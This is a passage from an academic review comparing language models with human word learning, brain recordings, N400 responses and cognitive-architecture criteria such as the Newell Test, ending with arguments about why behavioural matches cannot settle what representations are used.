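Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, agreed with an earlier version of this critique that shuffled data had undermined central results, but warned against applying it to the whole field. He pointed to larger studies that held out continuous stretches of recordings for testing and still found that models that predict the next word better have higher brain scores. One included scans of 100 people, and another used five hours of stories per person. He also suspected that the choice of voxels had affected the results. The usual test for the language network selects regions that respond strongly to all sentences, which may not be the regions whose responses vary most with meaning.

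The published version limits its conclusions to the three data sets. It also reports that only one of 28 studies of other recordings had shuffled its data. Each data set covers only five to ten people, so large models may overfit the noise and look worse than they are.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied a stricter test to three other sets of brain recordings. To count as aligned, a model had to predict responses better than controls such as time-shifted features, and match the pattern of agreement between brain recordings. Removing a particular kind of information from its features also had to worsen the corresponding predictions. None of the 146 combined comparisons passed.

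The negative result is weaker than it seems. Only 35 of 414 model predictions correlated positively with the brain recordings before any controls. Many other studies find positive correlations, so the features or the method may have captured little of what the models contain. One person's recordings also failed the test as a model of another person's on one data set, although repeated recordings passed on another. Because some brains fail the test, a model's failure can't show that it is unlike a brain, but the test does show that a positive score can fall far short of alignment.

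Tests that vary the language or the model provide evidence that a brain score isn't just an artifact of timing. Parra (2026), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, found that correlations between models and brain responses persist when researchers reduce the vectors to fewer dimensions or use other similarity measures, and that the correlations depend on training on human language. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that models predicted brain responses to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But neither surprisal nor a measure of how much each layer compresses its information tracked how the brain scores changed across layers. The researchers conclude that the scores may mainly reflect word meanings that models and brains share, and are less informative about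 shared computation.

*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) supports the first half of that conclusion. Its researchers sorted the features of GPT2-XL by type and found that those related to meaning explained 88 percent of the variation that the model captured. However, a random set of features with the same total activity explained about half. Its correlation with the recordings was 0.213, against about 0.285 for the meaning-related features. Squared, these are 0.045 and 0.081, out of 0.092 for the full model. The part that only meaning-related features could explain was 52 percent.

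The fit is also poor in some areas of meaning. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* (2024) used a language model to suggest what distinguished the story passages where predictions failed. The two main themes were social and emotional understanding, and physical common sense. Fine-tuning GPT2-XL on material about these themes brought its predictions closer to people's brain responses. Both data sets consisted of stories, which are full of feelings and social situations, so other kinds of text might show different gaps.

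A good brain score doesn't show that the brain learns by predicting words. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) propose that learning to predict text may lead a model to discover features that are useful for many purposes, and that the brain could use the same features without having learned them by prediction. For example, the word *canary* might call up *bird* and *yellow* in both the model and the brain, but this wouldn't show how either one learned those links.

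The weights in step 3 create a more general problem. Because they can combine a model's 1,600 numbers in any proportion, two models that organize meaning differently may both be able to predict the same voxel. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested how well such fitting identifies the right model. It simulated answers to odd-one-out questions from each of 20 vision models in turn, then fitted all 20 to those answers. The model that had produced the answers didn't always fit them best. With real people, nobody knows which model should fit best, so this kind of mistake would go unnoticed.

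One way to limit the freedom is to compare single numbers in a model with the brain instead of weighted combinations. Rotating a set of vectors preserves the cosines and distances between them but changes the individual numbers. For example, rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71). If only distances mattered, a randomly rotated model should match the brain as well as the original. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) found that the original numbers did better than randomly rotated ones for brain responses and for features of meaning such as how pleasant a word is. The best possible rotation did much better than either. Individual numbers are therefore slightly interpretable, but far less so than combinations of them. The brain data came from the same passage experiments that Hadidi and colleagues criticized, so the brain result may partly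 reflect sentence length and position.

Interventions would be stronger evidence here too. Greta Tuckute and colleagues used GPT2-XL to choose new sentences that should increase or reduce activity in the brain's language network. Activity nearly doubled for some sentences and almost disappeared for others. Position or timing can less easily explain this result than a model's fit to existing recordings. But a model could choose such sentences by recognizing which ones are strange, and those may take the brain more effort to process whatever they mean.

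Researchers have also used brain data to change models. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a study that adjusted ten models along directions their vectors shared with brain recordings, which raised their accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 13 percentage points. This shows that the shared directions affect the models' performance, but better performance needn't mean that a model reasons more like a person.

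### The N400

Functional MRI is too slow to follow single words in ordinary reading, but electrodes on the scalp are fast enough. One signal they record is the N400, a negative voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger for words that fit their context poorly. Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard discovered it in 1980 with sentences such as "He spread the warm bread with socks". The N400 is the slower electrical response that later layers often predicted better in the study by Kuribayashi and colleagues.

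Researchers disagree about what the brain is doing when it produces an N400. It may be registering an error in its prediction of the next word, or it may be fitting the word into the sentence only after reading it. *Toward a Neurobiologically Plausible Model of Language-Related, Negative Event-Related Potentials* (2019) finds good evidence for prediction but concludes that a mixture of the two is likely.

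If the N400 reflects prediction, surprisal is the natural quantity in a model to compare it with. If it reflects fitting the word into its context, the better choice may be how much a new word changes the model's representation of the sentence. Milena Rabovsky, Steven Hansen and James McClelland took the second approach in 2018 with a small neural network that learned what simple sentences described. The size of the change at each word reproduced 16 findings about the N400.

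In 2020, Allyson Ettinger turned sentences from earlier brain experiments into tests for BERT. She chose cases where the N400 and people's considered answers differ, so that a model could match one without matching the other.

In one set, a man has just scored a touchdown, and the reader is told that he enjoys nothing more than a good game of ___. People expect *football*. *Baseball* and *monopoly* are both poor endings, but *baseball* produces a smaller N400, apparently because it is closer in meaning to *football*. Another set compares "which customer the waitress had served" with "which waitress the customer had served". Only the first is likely, yet the N400 to *served* is about the same in both. A third set includes the true sentence "A robin is not a tree" and the false sentence "A robin is not a bird". *Tree* produces a larger N400 than *bird*, even though it makes the sentence true.

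BERT usually favored the good endings in the first two sets, though it distinguished them less sharply than people do. In simple sentences about things like robins, it favored *bird* whether or not the sentence contained *not*. On these sentences, BERT was a bad model of what people believe but a rather good model of the N400, which was also insensitive to *not*. However, Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg found in 2008 that the N400 does respond to *not* when the negative sentence is a natural thing to say, so a model that was always insensitive to negation would match the N400 only on unnatural negative sentences.

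Later models predict the N400 well in ordinary cases. James Michaelov, Seana Coulson and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2022 that surprisal from GPT-3 and two relatives of BERT predicted its size better than human guesses about the next word did. One reason is that language models give higher probabilities to related words, even ones people would not guess. The readers' N400s showed that they expected *painting* more than *toothbrush* after "in a long", though people asked to complete that sentence would offer neither word. A language model gives *painting* a higher probability because the word is associated with museums, so it captures a difference that people's guesses miss.

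That success can turn into a mismatch as models improve. A stronger model should give *served* a higher surprisal after the unlikely order, because customers rarely serve waitresses. This would bring it closer to people's understanding of the sentence but further from their N400. Many experiments with reversed roles find that the brain responds to the reversal with a later positive voltage, the P600. Surprisal is a single number for each word, so it can't match both responses when they differ. A researcher who looked only at the N400 would count a model's insensitivity to the reversal in its favor.

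## How models learn, and published lists of requirements

A model could give the same answers as people, have difficulty with the same questions and predict people's brain activity, yet still have learned in a way that no person could. Some researchers accept this because they think a model only has to predict human behavior well. Others think a model can't explain what people know about words if people could not have learned it that way. Louise Connell and Dermot Lynott, psychologists at Maynooth University in Ireland, argued for the stricter view in 2024 and set three conditions for a plausible model. It should learn by a mechanism that people could also use, and from an amount of text that a person could take in over a lifetime. Researchers should also not treat it as a full account of word meaning, because people connect words not only to other words but also to what they see, hear and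 do, which psychologists call grounding.

### Counting and learning from errors

Models that count which words occur together learn by adding one to a number in a table each time, for example, *tea* appears near *cup*. Psychologists call this kind of learning Hebbian, meaning that a link between two things grows stronger whenever they occur together. Connell and Lynott consider it plausible for people because the learner only has to accumulate experience and never has to find out that it was wrong.

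Models that learn by predicting words do have to find out. In the example of the stirred coffee, the model gave *spoon* a probability of 0.84, *finger* 0.11 and *pencil* 0.04. Suppose the text continues with *pencil*. Training then changes the score of each word in proportion to

(1 if the word occurred, otherwise 0) − probability

so *pencil* goes up by 0.96 units, *spoon* goes down by 0.84 and *finger* by 0.11. An algorithm called backpropagation works backward through the layers, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all of them. If *spoon* had followed, its correction would have been only 0.16. A counting model would have added one to its table in either case, so it learns as much from an expected word as from a surprising one.

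Psychologists disagree about whether people could learn by backpropagation. Mandera, Keuleers and Brysbaert, whose work on priming favored models that predict words over models that count them, think that learning from errors fits what psychologists know about learning from reward. Critics reply that backpropagation makes a network forget old material when it trains on new material. A network trained only on financial news and then only on river guides could lose the financial meaning of *bank*, whereas a person who learned the two meanings in that order would keep both.

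Connell and Lynott point out that models that predict words do no better overall than models that count them across a wide range of psychological tasks. They conclude that researchers can avoid the dispute by using counting models. That works for studies of similarity or priming, but nobody has built a counting model that can follow an instruction or explain an invented idiom.

They rate transformers, the network design behind BERT, GPT and nearly all current language models, as the least plausible. Transformers learn by backpropagation, companies often train them further on human ratings, and they are so complex that nobody can fully explain how they produce their answers. The last reason is weaker than the other two because it concerns how well researchers understand the model, and researchers don't fully understand the brain either.

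### How many lifetimes of text

A full day of social interaction exposes a person to about 32,000 words, and a literate adult can read that many in a couple of hours. Over 20 years, 32,000 words a day adds up to about 234 million (32,000 × 365 × 20). Connell and Lynott use a range from about 200 million words for a 20-year-old who rarely reads to 2 billion for an avid reader over 60.

Llama 3, an open-weights model that Meta released in 2024, learned from about 15 trillion tokens, according to *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026). If a token averages three-quarters of a word, as is typical in English, that is about 11 trillion words. This is about 5,600 times the 2 billion words an avid reader meets in a lifetime, and about 56,000 times the 200 million words the young non-reader has met. The table shows the same calculation for other models. The figure for Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind,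 comes from BabyLM (2026), a yearly competition to train models on human amounts of text.

| Model | Words of training text | Avid readers over 60 | 20-year-olds who rarely read |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSA | 4.6 million | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Largest BabyLM models | 100 million | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| CBOW, as Lake and Murphy tested it | 630 billion | 315 | 3,150 |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 700 | 7,000 |
| Llama 3 | about 11 trillion | 5,600 | 56,000 |

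LSA was trained on 4.6 million words, which is less than five months of conversation and so below the human range. Too little training text can therefore make a model fail a test, just as too much can help it pass.

The comparison is also partly unfair to the models, because a child hears words while looking at things, handling them and getting replies, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Llama 3 started from random numbers and had only text. The thousands of lifetimes of text show that Llama 3 is not a model of how people learn words, but it could still have ended up with the right meanings.

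Models can learn word similarity from much less text. Connell and Lynott list several counting and predicting models, including versions of BEAGLE, that learned from amounts of text a person might encounter and did well on similarity, synonym or priming tasks. Other abilities seem to need more than a lifetime of text, and the BabyLM competition gives the best evidence of which ones.

### Word meaning from a child's amount of text

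In the BabyLM competition, which has run since 2023, entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old has heard, or at most 10 million in a smaller track. Since 2025, the rules have limited training to about ten passes through the text.

Early entrants generally did well at judging word similarity, but later competitions put more weight on how well models use meanings. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models. EWoK tests whether a model can tell which of two situations makes a statement plausible. Scores on it rose a little during training but stayed close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. On GLUE, a set of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the models scored lower than people and a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

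The newest scores are from the 10-million-word track of 2026. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, list ten leading entries on the public leaderboard of September 8, two of them their own. These are the ranges on three of the tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Ten leading models | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | prefer the grammatical sentence of two | 67.1–73.1 | 50 |
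| GlobalPIQA | judge everyday physical actions | 36.1–40.7 | 37.5 |
| Entity Tracking | say where things are after several moves | 16.6–29.4 | 20, with five options as in 2025 |

A child hears roughly ten million words in the first two to five years. A five-year-old knows where a toy is after someone moves it from a drawer to a box, but most of the models trained on that many words did little better than guessing on such questions. They were much better at grammar. Every paragraph of their training text contains many examples of word order and agreement, but a fact such as what happens to a glass dropped on a stone floor may never come up.

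Small models may also be unable to learn from what they have just read. Charpentier and colleagues gave the BabyLM models their tasks as written instructions and found that so little training didn't produce reliable learning from context. They cite a 2022 finding that the parts of a network that support such learning develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly a lifetime of words or more for an avid reader. This matters for Lake and Murphy's requirement about how people change their beliefs when told something. GPT-4o could use the definitions of invented idioms, but it probably needed far more text than any child hears before it could learn this way.

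Even when small models learn what verbs mean, their knowledge may depend on the kind of text they learned from. *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?* (2026) tested models on pairs of sentences that differ only in the verb, where only one of the two verbs fits. Models did well only when the test sentences came from the same kind of text as their training data. Those trained on speech to children did badly on sentences from the British National Corpus, a general collection of English, and those trained on the corpus did badly on sentences from speech to children. The researchers take this as a sign that their test measures real knowledge of how verbs behave in a particular kind of text. But a child who learned *pour* at the dinner table would understand it in a newspaper, so the result can also be evidence against the models' psychological plausibility.

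Some of the failures may come from words that never appeared in the training text. To avoid this, *Baby Scale* (2026), which trains models on the language that individual children heard, drops every test item containing a word missing from its recordings. The kind of sentence in the training text matters too. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) describes a study of German in which models learned vocabulary better from fragments, which are common in speech to children, and grammar better from complex sentences.

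### Grammar from a child's amount of text

The usual test of grammar is BLiMP, which consists of pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Charpentier and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with the amount of training, and that some models trained on 100 million words scored close to the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

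*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares studies from 2021 to 2026 and concludes that models trained on about as many words as a child encounters generally don't reach human level. It reports BLiMP scores of about 81 percent for models trained on 10 million words and 86 percent for those trained on 100 million. In the study that introduced BLiMP, individual people agreed with the answer key about 89 percent of the time, and the majority vote of several people agreed with it about 96 percent of the time. The score for 100 million words is close to the individual figure but well below the majority figure.

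Bazin and colleagues also doubt that the models' training was much like a child's. A model that goes through 100 million words ten times sees a billion words, and the repetition gives it chances to learn that no child gets. The organizers defended repetition in the early competitions by arguing that people can return to their memories, which Bazin and colleagues call an unsupported assumption. The text also often differed from what children hear. Only about 10 percent of the 2024 winner's training text was speech to children, and the 2025 winner in the smaller track used none. Adding such speech has had mixed effects on models' grammar. Speech to children may teach people well because of things that a text file doesn't preserve, such as the pointing and shared attention that come with it.

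### The order in which children learn words

A model with a plausible learning process should also learn words in roughly the order that children do. Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen designed a test of this in 2022, and BabyLM adopted it. Researchers save copies of the model throughout its training, measure the average surprisal of each word in each copy, and fit an S-shaped curve to each word's results. The model counts as having learned a word when the curve is halfway down, which is at 10 bits if the surprisal of *dog* falls from 15 bits to 5. The researchers then correlate the point in training when the model learned each word with the age at which children learn it, according to a large database of children's vocabularies.

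Chang and Bergen found that models depend on word frequency far more than children do. Children say *ball* and *dog* long before *of*, though *of* is much more common. Concreteness also affected models and children differently, which Chang and Bergen saw as a sign that children's experience of the world matters for learning words.

The BabyLM models have not closed this gap. The 2026 leaderboard combines word order with a test of how well a model's surprisal predicts reading times. The reading score is the share of the remaining variation that surprisal accounts for:

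q = (R₁² − R₀²) / (1 − R₀²)

R₀² is the share of variance in reading times explained by word length, frequency and similar features, and R₁² is the share explained when surprisal is added. If surprisal raises the share from 20 to 24 percent, q is 0.04/0.80, or 5 on a scale of 100. The score for the order in which a model learns words is a correlation with children's order, which the scoring program sets to zero if it could easily be due to chance. The ten leading models' averages of the two scores ranged from −3.7 to 4.1. Adding surprisal can hardly make the prediction of reading times worse, so the model that averaged −3.7 almost certainly learned words in an order that had a slight negative correlation with children's.

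These scores are also unstable. In 2025, when the human-likeness measure included more tests, two versions of one model that differed only in a training detail scored 58.0 and 58.3 on language tasks but 26.7 and 8.4 on human-likeness. A single high score is therefore weak evidence that a model learns as children do.

### Meanings that text leaves out

If children learn *ball* early because they see and throw balls, a model trained only on text might learn some features of a word better than others. Qihui Xu and colleagues tested this in 2025 by comparing people's ratings of about 4,400 words with language models' ratings. Some ratings were unrelated to the body, such as how pleasant a word is. Others measured how strongly people experience what a word refers to through sight, smell or another sense, or by moving a part of the body. The models' ratings matched people's best on the features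 unrelated to the body, less well on the senses, and least well on movement. Models trained on images as well as text matched people better on visual features, but they were also newer, so images may not be the only reason.

In *Grounded Concreteness*, Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) tried to isolate the effect of images. Meta built its Llama 3.2 vision models by adding image-processing parts to existing Llama 3.1 text models, so the researchers could compare each vision model with the text model inside it. They gave both models only text. If the vision models did better, they must have learned something from images that helps with words.

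The researchers used published concreteness ratings, from 1 to 5, for about 40,000 English words, and gave each question the average rating of its words. They also measured attention entropy. When a transformer adjusts a word's vector, it assigns a weight to every word it can draw on, and the weights add up to 1. Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread. It is 0 bits if all the weight is on one word and 2 bits if four words share it equally. Abstract words such as *justice* should depend more on context than concrete words such as *apple*, so their entropy should be higher and concreteness should correlate negatively with entropy.

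| Measure | Text model | With images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, smaller pair | 68.0% | 77.5% |
| Correct answers, larger pair | 78.8% | 85.5% |
| Spread of the most concrete words, smaller pair | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Spread of the most concrete words, larger pair | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Concreteness and entropy, smaller pair | −0.12 | −0.16 |
| Concreteness and entropy, larger pair | −0.02 | −0.10 |
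| Distance from human ratings, larger pair | 10.1 | 9.4 |

All the differences favor the vision models, and their lead in correct answers was also largest on the most concrete questions. The larger vision model's concreteness ratings came closer to people's as the words became more concrete, while the text model's ratings showed no reliable trend.

Images may not explain these differences, though. When Meta announced the vision models, it said it had left the language model's weights unchanged while training the image parts, so that the models would handle text as before. If so, the two models in a pair should answer text-only questions almost identically, and a gain of nearly ten points must have another cause. One possible cause is instruction tuning, which greatly improved the fit to human judgments in the study by Studdiford and colleagues. The spread of words is also doubtful evidence,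 because the researchers measured it after reducing the vectors to two dimensions with a method that distorts distances. A correlation of −0.10 also accounts for only 1 percent of the variation.

Earlier work on simpler models suggests that grounding matters most when text is scarce. Connell and Lynott cite a 2023 study in which visual information improved word vectors learned from a very small collection of text but did little for vectors learned from far more text than a person meets. They speculate that experience of the world makes up for a lack of language early in life. Language models can also predict how people blind from birth judge the colors of objects, so people, too, can learn from language about things they can't perceive. A model without vision could be a plausible account of that part of meaning. In Connell and Lynott's view, it is implausible only if its users claim that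 it covers all of meaning.

### Languages that people could not learn

Noam Chomsky and others have objected that a language model can learn even languages that no child could. If so, its success with English would not help explain why people learn English. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training GPT-2 on English and on altered versions of it, such as one in which a fixed rule shuffled the words of every sentence. GPT-2 learned real English more easily. Two studies in 2025 repeated the experiment in more languages and came to different conclusions.

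Many of the alterations are reversible. If every sentence is written backward, anyone who knows this can restore the original, so the backward text is in principle exactly as predictable. A perfect learner with unlimited text would reach the same perplexity on both. Any lasting difference therefore shows what is easy or hard for the network itself to learn, which is what the dispute is about.

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained a small GPT-2 on translations of the same sentences in 12 languages, with about 10 million words in the English version. They also made "impossible" versions of each language by shuffling the words in various ways or reversing them. Each real language had a lower average perplexity than all its altered versions at every stage of training, except Italian, which was about as hard as a version with neighboring words swapped. Perplexity separated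 real from altered languages less well when the researchers compared all the languages at once. Real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for GPT-2 than English with its words shuffled in groups of three. A classifier that used perplexity to tell real languages from altered ones scored 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

They also tried noun phrases in orders that no known language uses, such as "books three the good". GPT-2 predicted these at least as well as the real orders. A fixed order is easy to predict because it removes exceptions such as "a beautiful five days". However, when tests compared the order a model was trained on with an altered one, models trained on the two orders that no language uses preferred their own order less consistently than models trained on real languages. Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 has a soft preference for human languages.

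Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found no such preference. They trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia in nine languages and on six altered versions of each. The real language was easier to learn in 28 of the 54 comparisons, and chance would give 27. It was easier in eight of nine languages when neighboring words were swapped, but in only two of nine when whole sentences were reversed or when the first and third words changed places.

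| | Yang and colleagues | Ziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 12 | 9 |
| Text | translations of the same sentences | Wikipedia |
| Splitting of text | existing tokenizers, with parts of words | whole words at spaces |
| Real language easier than reversed | in all 12 languages | in 2 of 9 |

The two studies directly conflict on reversal. They used different languages, texts, tokenizers and training settings, any of which could matter. Yang and colleagues trained each model three times from different random starting points. Ziv and colleagues apparently trained only one model per text, since they report about 81 hours of training at about an hour per run, which matches nine versions of each of nine languages. With a single run, chance can decide which of two nearly identical curves is lower. Ziv and colleagues admit that the settings could change the results but argue that a sound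 test shouldn't be so sensitive to them. That argument applies to both studies, because if the outcome depends on the tokenizer, neither a soft preference nor the lack of one is a firm property of language models. Both studies also used GPT-2, which is far smaller than current models.

The dispute is about grammar and the learning claim, and has little bearing on word meaning. A program that counts which words share a sentence learns exactly the same vectors when the words within each sentence are shuffled. It could therefore represent *dog* well without learning anything about English word order.

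### The Newell Test

Connell and Lynott limit how a model may learn, whereas Allen Newell's older criteria start from what a mind can do. Newell complained that psychologists built theories of single experiments and lost sight of the whole mind. Some theories of short-term memory, for example, matched the laboratory data but couldn't explain how a person with such a memory could function intelligently. He published two lists of 13 criteria for a theory of the mind, one in 1980 and one in 1990. In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere reduced them to 12, named the result the Newell Test, and graded two theories on it, including their own.

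Anderson and Lebiere's theory, ACT-R, is a production system like Newell and Simon's, with added quantities that determine how quickly it retrieves a memory and which rule it applies. The other theory they graded was classical connectionism, which explains thought by networks of simple units that learn by changing the strength of their connections. Today's language models developed from these networks of the 1980s. Anderson and Lebiere used five grades, from best to worst, and the last column of the table grades OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the same way. The grades in that column are rough, and are based on the evidence in earlier sections and on what chat models can generally do.

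| Criterion | Connectionism | ACT-R | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behavior | mixed | better | better |
| Human speed | worse | best | worse |
| Useful behavior in the real world | better | better | better |
| Vast knowledge | worse | mixed | best |
| Coping with the unexpected | mixed | better | mixed |
| Combining knowledge | worse | mixed | better |
| Natural language | better | worse | best |
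| Self-awareness | worse | worse | worse |
| Learning from the environment | better | better | mixed |
| Development | better | worse | worse |
| Evolution | worst | worst | worst |
| Realization in the brain | best | worse | mixed |

Scoring the grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) gives connectionism and ACT-R the same total, 36. But they did well on almost opposite criteria, so the grades on individual criteria are more useful than the total.

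Astra's high grades are easy to defend. Anderson and Lebiere propose to test language by having a system read a passage and answer questions about it, which current models do very well. To combine knowledge, they require a single system to make everyday inferences and analogies without being set up for the particular case. Astra got almost every question right on a single try in the exam by Kelly and colleagues, which asks things most people find easy, though more than half of the questions include an image and so also test vision.

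Astra gets a low grade for speed, even though it can answer faster than a person, because Anderson and Lebiere apply that criterion to learning as well and object to a theory in which learning something would take a lifetime. Its grade for self-awareness is low because self-awareness includes knowing what one knows, and the models that Li and colleagues tested could barely predict which questions they would fail. Its grade for learning is mixed because what it learns in a conversation doesn't change its weights.

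Anderson and Lebiere acknowledge that Newell's criteria are not sufficient for a theory of the human mind. They can imagine a system that meets all the criteria but doesn't correspond to the mind, and they also require a theory to match the details of human behavior.

### Where the two lists disagree

Astra does worse on Connell and Lynott's conditions. Its learning mechanism is the one they rate least plausible. OpenAI doesn't publish how much text it trained Astra on, but Llama 3 had already used thousands of lifetimes' worth two years earlier. Astra partly meets the grounding condition because it can take in images, but it has no experience of handling objects. It is easier to defend as a model of only the part of meaning that people learn from language and pictures than as a model of all meaning.

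The same fact can count for Astra on one list and against it on the other. Its enormous amount of training text gives it the vast knowledge that Newell asks for, but exceeds Connell and Lynott's limit. The lists conflict most over learning by backpropagation. Anderson and Lebiere gave networks that learned this way their highest grade for realization in the brain and a good one for learning, while Connell and Lynott call the method controversial. A text-only model would lose little on Newell's list for lack of grounding, which has no separate criterion there, though coping with the unexpected involves perception and action. Both lists count speed against Astra, because no person could learn from as much text as it did.

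BEAGLE, the counting model that predicted word associations, shows the opposite pattern. It meets Connell and Lynott's requirements about as well as any language model does, because it learns by accumulating associations, some versions were trained on about as much text as a person encounters, and researchers can easily treat it as one component of word meaning. It would fail most of the Newell Test, because it can't hold a conversation, plan or act.

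The lists disagree because they apply to different things. Anderson and Lebiere grade theories of the whole mind, which have to explain how one system can do so much. Lake and Murphy's five requirements are similar in this respect, though they cover only the use of words. Connell and Lynott judge whether a model could describe one part of the mind, the knowledge that comes from hearing and reading words. A psychologist who wants to know what people could learn about *dog* from the words that appear around it has good reason to prefer BEAGLE. One who wants to know how a single system can understand a request for a butter knife and also act on it will learn more from Astra, even though no child could have learned as it did.

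## Why no set of matches settles the question

A model could give the same ratings as people, make the same mistakes and have difficulty with the same questions, yet store meanings in a different form. This is because different representations can produce the same behavior if the processes that use them also differ. John Anderson proved a general version of this in 1978.

### Anderson's proof

Psychologists in the 1970s disagreed about what people have in mind when they picture something. Some thought people store an imagined chessboard as something like a picture. Others thought they store abstract statements about it, such as that a knight attacks the king. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, concluded that behavior alone could not decide between the two.

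A theory of representation predicts nothing until someone adds the processes that use the representation. Anderson distinguished three. An encoding process E turns a stimulus into an internal state, a process T turns one internal state into another, and a decoding process D turns a state into a response. Let f be a one-to-one recoding, a rule that gives every state a new state of its own, so that an inverse rule f⁻¹ can always recover the original. Someone who prefers the recoded states can then propose these processes:

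E* = E, then f

T* = f⁻¹, then T, then f

D* = f⁻¹, then D

Suppose a stimulus puts the original system in state I, T turns I into J, and D turns J into the answer "yes". The rival system starts in f(I). Its T* uses f⁻¹ to recover I, applies T to get J, and recodes J as f(J). Its D* then uses f⁻¹ to recover J and applies D to answer "yes". However many steps there are, each f⁻¹ cancels the f before it, so the two systems always give the same answers and pass through matching states in the same order.

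Anderson argued that the rival need not be slower, even though it seems to do more work at each step. Its inventor can assume that it does this work faster, so that T* takes exactly as long as T. Ruling this out would require knowing how quickly the brain carries out such operations, which nobody knew. Anderson added that there is usually a simpler way to compute T* than undoing the recoding and then redoing it.

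Word vectors show both points. Let a model represent *dog* as (1, 0) and *cat* as (0.8, 0.6), which have a cosine of 0.80, and let f double the first coordinate. The vectors become (2, 0) and (1.6, 0.6), and their cosine is

(2 × 1.6 + 0 × 0.6) / (2 × 1.71) = 0.94

If people's ratings fit 0.80, the new vectors look wrong. But a process that halves the first coordinate before taking the cosine gets 0.80 again. It doesn't even need a separate step for this, because it can count the first coordinate a quarter as much in the cosine itself:

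(2 × 1.6 / 4 + 0 × 0.6) / (√(2² / 4 + 0²) × √(1.6² / 4 + 0.6²)) = 0.8 / (1 × 1) = 0.80

A correlation between cosines and human ratings is therefore evidence about the vectors and the cosine together. A low correlation may only mean that the cosine is the wrong way to compare those vectors. Jones and colleagues also adjusted how the vectors are used when they kept the symmetric cosine and added a choice rule to explain why *stork* brings *baby* to mind more often than *baby* brings *stork* to mind.

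Anderson's own example was an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter, such as R, and decided whether it was normal or mirror-reversed. One model stores the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares, turns the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored R. Anderson's rival model stores a list of lines and angles, including the angle of the letter's tilt, and changes that angle in small steps. Both models take longer when the letter is tilted further. Anderson pointed out that assuming a number changes slowly is no more arbitrary than assuming a mental picture turns slowly.

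### What behavior can still rule out

In *Distinguishing theories of representation* (1978), Frederick Hayes-Roth argued that Anderson's theorem, published the same year, doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. He considered it a fallacy to assume that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories, and argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

The objection is strongest when one theory keeps information that the other throws away. If f drops the second coordinate instead of doubling the first, *dog* becomes (1) and *cat* becomes (0.8). Both now point the same way, so their cosine is 1, and no later process can recover the original 0.80. Something like this happened to LSA when Landauer and Dumais compressed its vectors too far. People lose information in the same way when they remember a sentence's meaning but not its wording.

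Anderson's theorem applies only if the rival theory preserves every distinction the original makes. He thought pictures and statements met this condition, because a complete enough description can contain everything in a picture. So the dispute was partly about whether the theories psychologists actually defend are recodings of one another, which has to be checked case by case.

Anderson also insisted that a model can be proved wrong even if it is not unique. If the original model predicts that people will rate *dog* and *cat* as less similar than they do, its recoded version makes the same wrong prediction, and one experiment refutes both. He thought psychologists should try to build any model that accounts for the known results, which nobody had yet done for mental imagery, and worry less about which of its equivalents is the true one. He noted that physicists made progress while describing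 light both as waves and as particles.

Anderson also considered choosing between equivalent models by their simplicity or their efficiency, but the two criteria conflict. The simplest theory has one kind of representation for everything, while efficient systems tend to have special formats for different kinds of information. The programming language LISP originally had only lists, and its users later added arrays and strings because lists were too slow for some jobs. By analogy, Anderson found it plausible that people have separate formats for visual, verbal and abstract information. He doubted that either criterion could reveal what the formats are like.

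### Two programs with the same outputs

The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, starts from a more general fact: any procedure that computes something has endless alternatives that compute the same thing. He borrows an example from Owen Flanagan. A computer receives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and prints 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 126. It may be using

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

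or the same formula with 2n − n at the end instead of n. The two agree on every later number as well, such as 727 for 7. Flanagan was inclined to accept both as explanations of what the computer does. Buller disagrees, because the two programs make the computer pass through different states, so at most one of them describes it correctly. They are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

Buller argues that response times can help decide between the two programs only if each kind of step in a program corresponds to a regular kind of brain state. The second program has more to do, so it should take longer. But if subtracting n were one sort of brain event on Monday and another on Tuesday, with a different duration each time, an extra subtraction would not predict a longer response, and timing could not distinguish the programs. Buller concludes that anyone who wants to test programs of the mind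 has to study the brain at the same time. His target is a common view in philosophy that every mental state is some brain state, but with no regular links between kinds of mental state and kinds of brain state.

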